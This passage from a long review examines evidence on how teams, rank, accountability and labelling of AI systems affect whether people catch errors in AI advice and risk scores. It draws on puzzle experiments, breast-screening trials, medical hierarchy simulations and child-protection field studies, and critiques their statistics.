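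Everybody first had one minute to answer the puzzle privately. Some teams then discussed it for a minute, gave a joint answer, and had another minute to reconsider after seeing the advice. Other teams saw the advice right after their private answers and discussed it for two minutes. Individuals had two minutes to consider the advice on their own.

| | Accuracy before advice or discussion | Final accuracy |
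|---|---|---|
| Teams that saw the advice first | 58% | 79% |
| Teams that discussed first | 50% | 75% |
| Individuals | not comparable | 69% |
| The advice itself | | 68% |

The figures before advice or discussion combine the members' private answers, weighted by how confident each member was.

The data are too limited to establish that teams beat individuals or that it is better to see the advice first, although the results point that way. None of the three arrangements was significantly more accurate than the advice alone. The teams that saw the advice first finished four percentage points ahead of those that discussed first, but they had started eight points ahead, so the teams that discussed first improved more. The teams that discussed first also had a minute less to think about the advice. Natali and colleagues suggest that early discussion may have entrenched the group's opinion,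 but the shorter time could also explain the pattern.

The paper also reports only six teams, although its test statistics and its average numbers of women and men per team fit seven better, with three seeing the advice first and four discussing first. The tests appear to treat each team's 19 answers as independent, which they aren't, because one very able student can raise a team's score on many puzzles. The paper's statistical confidence, though modest, is therefore probably still too high.

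The teams that discussed first still let us separate the effect of talking from the effect of the advice. Combining their private answers would have given 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and seeing the advice, with another minute to talk, reduced it to 19. Errors in these teams therefore fell more after the advice arrived than during the first discussion, although the paper concludes that deliberation with peers improves performance the most.

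Natali and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Teams did this less than individuals, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues found. Teams that discussed first did it least, but they were also more likely to stick to a wrong answer when the advice was right.

The tasks may explain the conflict. A team member who sees why a puzzle's answer is wrong can usually show the others, but nobody can show the members of a chatroom that a particular defendant will not reoffend. The puzzle-solvers also each committed to a private answer before seeing the advice, whereas the people judging defendants saw the prediction while reviewing each case. Either difference could have made the puzzle-solving teams harder to mislead.

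If this explanation is right, teams in public services should be better at catching errors that a member can demonstrate with evidence than errors that are a matter of judgement. A social worker who finds an earlier report under a misspelled surname can show it to the team, and a score that was wrong because it missed that report becomes hard to defend. A social worker who only thinks the score is too low for a family has no such evidence, so the team may fall back on the score to settle the matter. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same teams both kinds of error.

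### The extra weight of a colleague

When a colleague and an AI system agree, it is hard to tell which one persuaded the next person. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) separated their influence by giving both exactly the same accuracy in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*.

In the first study, 60 online participants played an assistant physician deciding between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, each from a human or an AI clinician. Every piece of information was right two-thirds of the time, and every clinician had supposedly received independent information about the patient.

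This makes it possible to calculate how much weight the advice should carry. If the two illnesses are equally likely to begin with, each piece of evidence doubles the odds in favour of the illness it points to. Suppose the symptom suggests appendicitis but two clinicians have diagnosed diverticulitis. The symptom cancels out one diagnosis, leaving odds of two to one for diverticulitis, a probability of 67%. If three clinicians have diagnosed it, the odds are four to one, or 80%. Participants should follow the majority in both cases, whether or not the clinicians are people.

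Zhong and colleagues found that what they call informational influence, where people change their minds because the advice is good evidence, was about equally strong for human and AI clinicians. Normative influence, which they define as any weight a source gets beyond what its accuracy justifies, was significantly weaker for the AI clinicians.

In serial review, the first reviewer's decision gets that extra weight. A supervisor who would question a score on its own may accept it once a social worker has agreed with it, even if the social worker, unlike the clinicians in the experiment, had no information of their own.

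In a second study, the human and AI clinicians differed in accuracy, and participants had to weigh that against the majority view. The preference for humans disappeared, and participants gave all the advice less weight than the statistics justified. Zhong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the combination of information was too demanding. Printing an accuracy figure beside each recommendation may therefore make staff discount both good and bad advice.

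The participants were individuals reading about imaginary colleagues, who could not argue or be offended, so the experiment probably measures the mildest form of social pressure. The pressure could be much stronger with a real colleague present.

### Two readers and a panel in breast screening

Breast screening allows researchers to study teams making real decisions. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flags something, a consensus discussion decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This process combines two of the arrangements from the first section, a double check followed by a deliberating team.

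The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI system as a third reader at a hospital in Stockholm. Any of the three could send a case to a consensus panel for discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues reported the results for 55,581 women in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. The three readers and the panel together found 269 cancers. The researchers worked out how many of these the panel would have seen under other arrangements.

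| Who reads the images before the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

By subtraction, the AI system was the only reader to flag 19 of the cancers, and the second radiologist was the only one to flag eight. Together, the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI system had missed. The second radiologist found some additional cancers, but the AI system, which made different mistakes, found more. This fits the theory that a second reviewer helps most when they know or notice something the first does not. Natali and colleagues cite another study of radiological double reading, in which majority votes among readers who were individually worse than an AI system could significantly outperform it.

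In a further analysis of the trial, published in *Radiology* in 2025, Dembrower and colleagues compared how often the panel recalled women depending on who had flagged their images. The panel recalled about 5% of women when only the AI system had flagged the image, and about 14% when one radiologist alone had flagged it.

When only one of the three readers flagged a woman, the panel was about three times as likely to recall her if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI system. Among the women the panel recalled, about 22% of those flagged only by the AI system had cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

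The percentage of recalled cases found to be cancer is a partly misleading guide to whether the panel was prejudiced against the AI system, because a panel that recalls only the most alarming AI flags will find cancer in a large share of them. A better comparison counts every flag, including those the panel dismissed. On these rounded figures, about one in 100 flags raised only by the AI system led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 200 raised only by a radiologist. The AI system's flags therefore deserved at least as much attention as a radiologist's, but they led to recall far less often.

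The panel could still have been right about nearly every case it dismissed. An AI system might produce a few striking findings among many that a radiologist can rule out at once, such as a harmless change already visible on an older scan. The figures count only cancers found after a recall, so they don't show how many women with cancer the panel sent home. To find out, researchers would have to follow the dismissed women for some years and count the cancers that appeared.

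The panels behaved very differently from the online groups, which followed the AI system too readily. Unlike those groups, the radiologists were experts who could examine the image themselves, and they had two colleagues' verdicts to weigh against the AI system's one. The extra weight that Zhong and colleagues found for human opinions would also push a panel away from the AI system's verdict. An office that worries only about automation bias could therefore miss the opposite failure, in which a team discusses a correct warning and rejects it because no person had raised it.

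### Strangers with nothing to lose

Apart from the radiologists and the professional pilots at Ames, participants in these team experiments were students or online workers who had little reason to care about the outcome. Zhong and colleagues paid two pence for each correct diagnosis and up to three pence more for a well-judged confidence rating, and the average bonus was 88 pence. A social worker whose decision affects a child's safety might check much more carefully, in which case the error rates in these experiments are too high. But a social worker also has far more cases to check than 19 puzzles, and real errors are seldom as frequent as planted ones, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors.

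The groups were also short-lived. The puzzle sessions lasted about an hour and a half, including the questionnaires. Colleagues who work together for years can learn which members tend to raise useful doubts, and also whose doubts the manager never wants to hear. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that they formed their teams without considering members' ability or who took the lead.

The most important factor is probably that participants risked little by disagreeing. The radiologists had real patients and continuing working relationships, but the recall figures are grouped by who flagged each case and do not show whose opinion prevailed. The nearest thing to a chain of command in the laboratory was Skitka's rule that only the pilot could press the buttons. Her pilots were chosen at random and held the position only for the session, so a co-pilot who spoke up risked at most a few awkward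 minutes.

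## Experiments on rank, accountability and willingness to challenge

Colleagues in a real office have more to lose by disagreeing than students and online workers do. A junior may notice an error and still not challenge the senior who accepted it. Having to answer to a superior may make people check more carefully, or choose whatever is easiest to defend. Managers may check an AI system's work differently if their employer treats the system as a member of staff. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and the most direct experiments on juniors and seniors did not involve AI.

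### When a senior gives a wrong order

In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) recruited 49 trainee anaesthetists at two Canadian universities for what they described as a study of teamwork. During a simulated operation, a senior anaesthetist told the trainee to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it. The researchers had introduced the senior, who was an actor, as a new specialist at the trainee's own university with whom the trainee could expect to work in the next few months. The trainees therefore believed they had a working relationship to protect, unlike the participants in most of the team experiments.

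The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to one of two scripted teams. In one, the nurses, surgeon and senior anaesthetist were formal and impersonal with each other. In the other, they were informal and friendly. Most trainees gave the blood in both teams. The researchers also scored how strongly each trainee challenged the order, and the median score was no higher in the friendly team. Second-year trainees typically asked an isolated question or stated an objection without pursuing it, while final-year trainees challenged the order more effectively.

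This result suggests that a friendly manager may not be enough to make juniors speak up. But a few minutes of scripted friendliness may not show the effect of a workplace that has been friendly for years. The 44 trainees interviewed afterwards described a steep hierarchy that they had learned to respect from the start of medical school.

The experiment also can't show how much of the obedience came from rank. Every trainee received the order from a superior, so we don't know how many would have given the blood if a fellow trainee had suggested it. Final-year trainees were closer in rank to the senior, which might have made them bolder, but they also knew more medicine.

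The interviews are more informative about how people avoid challenging a senior. One trainee decided to phrase an objection as a question so that the senior would not hear it as a challenge. Another had attached the bag of blood to the drip but did not consider that he had "given blood", because someone else had made the decision. A third took comfort in believing that regulators would never hold him ultimately responsible, since he was following a supervisor's directions. A junior in a benefits office might think the same way about a score that the team leader has already accepted.

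Some trainees defended the hierarchy, saying that somebody has to be in charge in a crisis and that senior staff usually know the most. This is also the best argument for letting only senior staff override an AI system, although benefits claims rarely have to be settled within minutes.

Simulations seem to reproduce at least some of the pressure of clinical hierarchy, though people may behave differently with actors than with real patients. *Facing hierarchy*, a study of obstetrics trainees, cites earlier work in which Calhoun and colleagues found that realistic simulations can recreate the hierarchy's social effects and produce similar errors.

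Burtscher (2020) analysed videos of 39 simulated acute-care teams of nurses, trainee doctors and consultants, and found that hierarchy had no significant effect on how often the nurses spoke up. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the blood experiment, because a nurse can speak often without ever contradicting a senior's mistake.

Training people to challenge a superior seems to help. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with others who had received only general teamwork training. Those with the specific training performed better in a simulated emergency. It is less clear how well such training works with a real boss. Sydor's team taught its trainees similar techniques straight after the simulation, but some still insisted in their interviews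 that they would avoid conflict with a consultant. Avoiding it may have been in their interest, since training a junior does not change how the senior reacts.

The trainees had clear grounds to refuse the order because they knew what the patient wanted, whereas a junior who sees a wrong AI risk score has to discover that it is wrong. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether juniors find errors, and more about what happens once they have found one. The worked example in the theory section assumed that a junior reports 70% of the errors they find. The operating-theatre results suggest that this could be optimistic if a senior has already endorsed the score.

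### Answering to someone for the result

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify your performance to someone else. Experiments on its effects have used automated aids much simpler than modern AI systems.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce the errors students make with an unreliable aid. They varied what the students were accountable for, and found less automation bias among those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

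Public offices hold staff accountable for many things besides accuracy. A social worker may have to explain every late assessment but never why they accepted a score. The experiment gives no reason to expect that worker to check scores more carefully, and deadline pressure could easily lead them to check less.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this gap disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. Accountability seems to have helped more when the aid was less reliable, as an oversight system needs it to.

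The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect on performance. The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

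The researchers did this analysis after they had seen the main result, and they did not assign the feeling of responsibility at random, so it is weak evidence that employers should cultivate that feeling instead of imposing it. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Alternatively, professional pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can add very little, and the same could be true of experienced social workers.

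When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. This is a problem for offices that require staff to write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. A worker could honestly record that the file supported the score without having found any supporting evidence in it. Comparing some of the written reasons with the files would give supervisors a better idea of whether staff check the recommendations.

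These experiments also leave out the fact that, in practice, staff often know what their manager wants to hear. If the manager is known to trust the system, agreeing with the score is the easiest way for staff to justify a decision. Accountability might then increase automation bias. This is an inference, and testing it would mean varying both the manager's opinion of the system and whether staff must justify their decisions.

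### When the AI system is a member of staff

Some companies now give AI systems names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their company listed AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on their own) on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers to take part in an experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors built in. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers varied the supposed author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee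 that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The analysis covers 813 managers, all from the private sector. They came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. The table shows the share of errors they caught. Its figures for the two kinds of employee are the average for the AI tool plus the estimated difference.

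| Supposed author | All managers | Managers whose companies list AI agents on charts |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 41% | 37% |
| AI employee | 41% | 30% |
| Human employee | 41% | 42% |

Across all managers, the label made almost no difference. Whatever they believed about the author, they missed well over half of the errors, even though they knew their job was to review the documents. This miss rate may be the most useful figure in the study for an agency that relies on a supervisor's signature.

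The label did matter for managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. The share of errors they caught was about seven percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 19%, when the author was labeled an AI employee rather than an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues report a 16% decline, but that figure is for a combined score that also reflects how many of the passages a manager flagged were really wrong.

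These managers also took less responsibility for the documents. Calling the system an employee reduced the share they assigned to themselves by about nine percentage points and increased the system's share by about eight. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that their company has an AI agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

In theory, a superior who has little time and trusts a subordinate may reasonably approve the subordinate's work without checking it. Putting an AI system on the organisation chart could create that trust without evidence that the system deserves it. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles explaining that managers start to think "it's already not my job".

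The evidence for this effect is fairly thin. If managers from companies with AI agents on their charts took part at the same rate as everyone else, there were only about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each supposed author. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign which companies put AI on the chart. Company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI didn't explain the pattern, but companies that make such an unusual choice may differ in other ways. These figures come from a preliminary draft of the paper from March 2026. HCAMag reports the same main result from a version published in July.

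The managers could also ask for a second review, and the results are more encouraging than the paper suggests. When asking cost nothing, 98% of those in the comparison group did so. The researchers then paid managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and took money from those who asked after catching most of them. Only 45% asked under these terms. An office that makes staff justify every request for a second opinion could see a similar drop.

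Among managers whose companies list AI agents on organisation charts, about 50% of those reviewing the AI tool's work asked for help despite the possible penalty, compared with 72% of those reviewing the AI employee's work. Wiles and colleagues interpret the higher rate as managers relying on someone else to do the checking. But the managers reviewing the AI employee's work caught only about 30% of the errors, so most of them should have asked for help. Their requests matched their performance better, by about 17 percentage points, than those of similar managers reviewing the AI tool's work. They did the first check worse than that group but were better at recognising that the documents needed a second one. Whether an organisation gains from this depends on how carefully the second reviewer reads the documents.

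The experiment placed the AI system below the manager. A risk score in a public agency often has the authority of the leaders who bought the system and told staff to use it, so a frontline worker might see it more as an instruction from above than as a draft from a subordinate. That could discourage checking in a different way, which Wiles and colleagues did not test.

### Seniority and experience

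Offices often send doubtful cases to a senior person because they expect experience to protect against bad advice. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the EDPS describes, gives some support to that expectation. When the AI system's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced.

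The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the novices to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Sending a case to a senior colleague will catch some of the errors that a junior would accept.

Experience may also help less when the system fails to raise an alarm. In one of Mosier's studies, more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. Long experience with a system that usually works could teach people that they don't need to check unless it alerts them. The same could happen to a supervisor who has seen thousands of accurate scores.

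Experience and rank often go together, but not always. A newly appointed manager may have the authority to override a score without much experience of the cases, while a social worker with 20 years of experience may have to ask permission. The radiology results are a reason to give more weight to the social worker's judgement, but not to the manager's.

### How public officials treat advice

The largest of these experiments on public officials comes from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran two studies with members of the public and one with civil servants. Participants imagined sitting on a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would lose their job.

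For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human-resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table shows how many followed the score.

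| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Members of the public treated the algorithm and the experts about equally, while civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no sign of automation bias.

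That conclusion depends on how the term is defined. The experiment tested whether people gave an algorithm's score more weight than an identical score from a human, not whether they accepted the algorithm's mistakes. It also put the contrary evidence right beside the score, whereas a busy caseworker can miss such evidence by not opening the file. Still, officials readily rejected a score when the reasons to doubt it were in front of them, so agencies could display the strongest contrary evidence next to each score.

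We also can't tell whether the civil servants were right to reject the scores or were ignoring good advice. They had no way to find out which teacher would do worst, and someone who believed the claimed 95% accuracy could reasonably have followed the score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third studies, they gave some participants a version in which the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Among members of the public, 12.3% followed the score against that teacher, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is weak because it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any bias would run against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The difference was also no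 larger for the algorithm than for human experts.

Civil servants did the reverse, with 5.0% following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% against the Dutch one. The timing probably matters, because they answered the survey in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud, using an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. Many of the civil servants brought up the scandal themselves. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the experts was smaller and no longer significant.

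*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* describes a hiring experiment in which 538 public managers each responded to four cases. When the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, the managers prioritized the AI system's advice over a human's.

Officials may follow whichever source is easier to defend, which could explain both results. Disagreeing with an algorithm was safer just after a scandal about a discriminatory one, while a manager worried about being accused of personal prejudice may find it safer to agree. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, accountability can change which advice officials follow without making them check any of it.

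In a separate study from the hiring research, public managers and an AI system each assessed real job candidates, 2,000 in all. The results suggest that combining the two assessments may reduce ethnic bias. This approach is close to parallel review, and it might suit managers who are reluctant to contradict a system, because they would give their own answer first.

### What nobody has tested together

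In experiments with automated aids, holding students accountable for accuracy reduced their errors, but holding professional pilots accountable had no clear effect. Researchers have also tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice, and whether managers check less when they think of an AI system as a subordinate. The claim that juniors hold back from challenging seniors comes from medical simulations without AI. Applying it to risk scores is a reasonable inference, because the fears that the trainees described had nothing to do with medical technology, but we can't use the simulations to estimate how many AI errors go unreported.

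A trial registered in 2026 comes closer to the conditions of a public office. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, planned to recruit 1,800 people for an online experiment on how frontline officials make decisions. The experiment combines three management styles, such as bureaucratic or participatory, with four descriptions of the values behind an AI system, which would put about 150 people in each of the 12 combinations. It is designed to test, among other things, whether officials are more willing to rely on the system when its stated values match the management style.

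The registry entry from June 2026 lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results, so it shows only what the researchers planned to study. The trial's main outcomes are officials' behaviour in imaginary situations, their perceptions of AI and their willingness to use it. The entry does not mention planted errors. Even a clear result might therefore show only that a style of management makes officials more willing to use AI, not whether they would notice when it was wrong.

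A more direct test would give officials a case with an incorrect AI score and evidence against it in the file. One group would be told that a colleague of the same rank had accepted the score, another would be told that their manager had, and a third would see only the score. The researchers would record whether each official opened the evidence, what they privately concluded and whether they objected. If officials found the error equally often in every group but objected less often when their manager had accepted the score, the office would need to change how it handles disagreement. If they didn't open the evidence when their manager had accepted the score, teaching them to speak up would do little good.

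## Field trials of risk scores in child protection

The clearest evidence on rank in the previous section came from simulated operations without AI. Several child protection agencies in the United States have tested risk scores on real reports, some of them with teams led by a supervisor. These trials provide good evidence of how having a score affects decisions, and sometimes children, but much weaker evidence of how rank affects the score's use.

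### A screening team at work

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how a large county in the western United States handles reports of maltreatment. A hotline worker takes the call and writes it up. A hotline supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police, closes calls that do not allege maltreatment, and passes most of the rest to a screening team.

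The team has a lead, who is a supervisor or administrator, and up to three caseworkers. They have an hour to review up to four reports. For each report, they go through the caller's account, the family's earlier reports and any criminal or court records, then screen it out, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation. Staff sign up for sessions several times a month around their main jobs, so the team's membership keeps changing.

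In December 2021 the county gave leads a dashboard with a risk score from 1 to 20, a category from "very low" to "very high" and a colour from green to red. The county told leads to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to run the discussion as before. Only the lead has access to the dashboard, so the lead can tell caseworkers the score at the start of the discussion or keep it until the end. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report when leads shared the score.

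If the team runs out of time on a busy day, the lead decides the leftover reports alone, because the county has to settle every report by the evening. On quieter days, a later team can take them. A heavy workload can thus replace a team's discussion with one senior person's decision on the days when that person has the least time to check anything.

The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The model uses 460 pieces of information, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. If one child is later removed and another is not, the model gives the first child the higher risk about 76% of the time. But it uses nothing from the current report, so a first report of a serious injury could get a low score. The team therefore always has information that the model lacks, and in theory a second reviewer is most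 useful in this situation.

### A score that only worked in the morning

The county's computer system could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this accident to study the score's effects in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one child to one report.

They conclude that the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to choose the informal assessment more often for the families they screened in. They found no matching increase in the screening of high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time, even as leads consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept opening the dashboard while giving the number little weight. It is hard to judge how quickly the effects faded because none of the regression tables separates early months from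 later ones.

The paper compares decisions by whether the lead used the score and, separately, by whether the score was available. The table adds up the paper's estimates that use the fullest set of statistical controls. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of reports that teams screened in.

| Risk category | Lead used the score | Score was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −2 | −4 |
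| Low | −9 | −4 |
| Medium | −9 | −2 |
| High | −4 | +5 |
| Very high | −2 | +2 |

The first comparison has a weakness because leads chose when to consult the score. A lead might open the dashboard mainly for puzzling cases, which would differ from the others anyway. The second comparison avoids that problem but shows a different pattern, with smaller falls for low-risk reports and a possible rise for high-risk ones.

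The design has a more basic problem. Haim and Vaithianathan present it as a difference-in-differences study, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon teams before the score arrived with the gap afterwards. After the score arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of the children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Those figures alone don't establish that the score made teams screen in more children, because morning teams may always have screened in more, and the score may have narrowed the gap.

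But the limitations section says that because timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not tell morning sessions from afternoon ones throughout the study period, which made a difference-in-differences estimate impossible. This contradicts the methods section, which gives the equation for one. That section does acknowledge that precise labels are missing for the period before the score was introduced, and it describes controls for the supervisor and the date to reduce the bias. Those controls cannot replace the missing difference between morning and afternoon sessions in that period. The results are best read as associations between the score and teams' decisions, not as good estimates of its effect.

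### How much depends on the lead

The same data give some indication of how decisions vary with the person in charge. Haim and Vaithianathan calculated adjusted R², the share of the variation in decisions that a statistical model accounts for, with a deduction for each extra variable. Adjusted R² was 0.027 for a model with the risk category and the use of the score, and 0.066 when they added an indicator for each lead.

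Who led the meeting accounted for about another 4% of the variation in whether a child was screened in, more than the risk category and the use of the score combined. In a larger sample, where the model used the score's availability instead, adding the leads raised the share of variation explained from 1.5% to 3.0%. The lead seems to matter at least as much as the score. Together they leave most of the variation unexplained, as expected in a model that omits what the caller alleged.

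These figures do not establish that leads impose their views on caseworkers, because the county did not assign leads to meetings at random. A lead who usually takes Monday mornings would see the weekend's reports, and one who often works on busy days would decide more leftover cases alone. Siblings named in one report also usually share a decision, so a lead who ran only a few meetings could look unusual by chance. The appendix on supervisors contains only a chart of the variation between them, with no text, so it does not settle these questions.

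The model also allows for different screening-in rates between leads, but it treats the score's effect as the same for every lead. Research on hierarchy needs to test that assumption. One lead might read out the score as a verdict, while another asks the caseworkers for their views first. These two leads could screen in cases at the same rate but differ greatly in their chances of catching a wrong score.

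Haim and Vaithianathan argue that automation bias is less of a concern in this county because a group discusses every report. They did not measure automation bias, and the laboratory evidence gives their argument little support. Online groups in Chiang's study followed a risk score more readily than individuals did, and two-person crews in Skitka's study missed about as many errors as people working alone.

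### Hiding the score from half the families

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a much stronger study in a large Colorado county. They randomly assigned which families would have a risk score available to the screening team. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Families kept their original assignment if reported again, so the researchers could follow children whose teams consistently had the score and children whose teams were never meant to have it.

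Three or four teams of about six members met each weekday morning, each with at least one supervisor. One member read out the full account of the call. Then someone, typically the supervisor, looked up the score and read it to the group, or found that the software did not show it. The team discussed the report until everyone agreed. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a score of 20 marked the 5% of cases with the highest risk of removal. Using the score was optional, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

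Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They report in the abstract that child injuries fell by 29%, but the fall in their main results table is 21%. The table also covers five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
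|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | 11% |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | 34% |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 8 | −44% | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 14% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 59% |

All six estimates point in the same direction, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The result for injuries is compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. When Grimon and Mills combined the six outcomes into one index of harm, it improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant. They had chosen the six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis in advance.

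For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to look it up but could not because the tool was temporarily down. Those children did no better than the comparison group, as we would expect if the score itself made the difference.

### What the teams did with the score

Teams screened in about 30% of children with or without the score, and investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. They seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate within each level of risk.

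Grimon and Mills give several pieces of evidence for this. Children whose reports the team closed later suffered less harm if the team had seen a score. Nobody investigated those families, so the improvement more likely came from the team's choice of which reports to close than from anything an investigator did. Investigators did not normally see the score, but they found injuries on about 11% of screened-in children when the team had seen it, compared with 6% when the team had not.

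The meeting notes suggest how the choice improved. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills believe that teams with the score did not have to piece together the family's history, so they could pay more attention to what the caller had just reported. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes.

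This is the closest the trials come to showing a team checking a score against other evidence. The evidence is indirect because the notes are one member's summary. The word "prior" may appear because somebody opened an old file, or only because the score prompted a remark about the family's past. The notes also do not record who raised each point, so we cannot determine from them whether a caseworker ever persuaded a supervisor not to trust the score.

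Teams closed some reports on children who received the highest possible score, 20, or would have received it if the tool had been in use. Without the tool, these children later had an index of harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only about 0.1 when teams could see the score. The difference falls slightly short of statistical significance, but it suggests that teams had good reasons when they closed a report despite a high score.

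A low score that falsely reassures a team about a child in danger is more frightening than a false alarm. A team that handles high scores well may still misjudge low ones, because a tired team can accept a low score and move on to the next case without having to explain why it closed the report, as it would after a high score.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the algorithm in their assumptions, for example by assuming that children it would have screened out would have come to no extra harm. Under realistic assumptions about the benefit of an investigation, teams using the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, although the gap was well within the margin of error. The teams probably improved on the algorithm's decisions, but the trial had no group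 of children whose cases the algorithm decided alone.

These teams' procedure may have helped. They heard the whole allegation before the score, and they had to agree unanimously, so in principle any caseworker could hold up a decision. Unanimity offers little protection if no caseworker wants to delay the supervisor. Every team followed the same procedure, so the trial cannot separate the procedure's effect from the score's.

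Team size varied from day to day, mostly between four and six. The estimated benefits were larger for bigger teams, but Grimon and Mills could not distinguish the difference from chance, and the county had not set team sizes at random. After watching the meetings, they thought that colleagues reinforced each other's use of the tool. Such social pressure to look up a score is useful only if someone on the team also feels free to disagree with the score.

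The analysis left out 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group, because its members did not consult the score. An earlier draft had included these children, which created a misleading pattern in the results. In both counties, then, how staff handled a score depended partly on whether the day's reports fitted into the regular meetings.

### Two more counties

Douglas County, also in Colorado, had introduced a similar tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), who evaluated it, randomised teams by day instead of randomising families, so a new report about the same family got a new random assignment, as Grimon and Mills explain.

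Randomising by team and day makes long-term effects on children harder to measure. If each draw had an even chance, a team would see the score of a family with three reports at least once in seven out of eight cases, leaving few frequently reported families whose scores were never seen to serve as a comparison. But this design makes it easier to study how teams behave. When the same meeting handles some families with scores and others without, habits from one case can carry over to the next. Grimon and Mills found no sign of such spillovers, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out.

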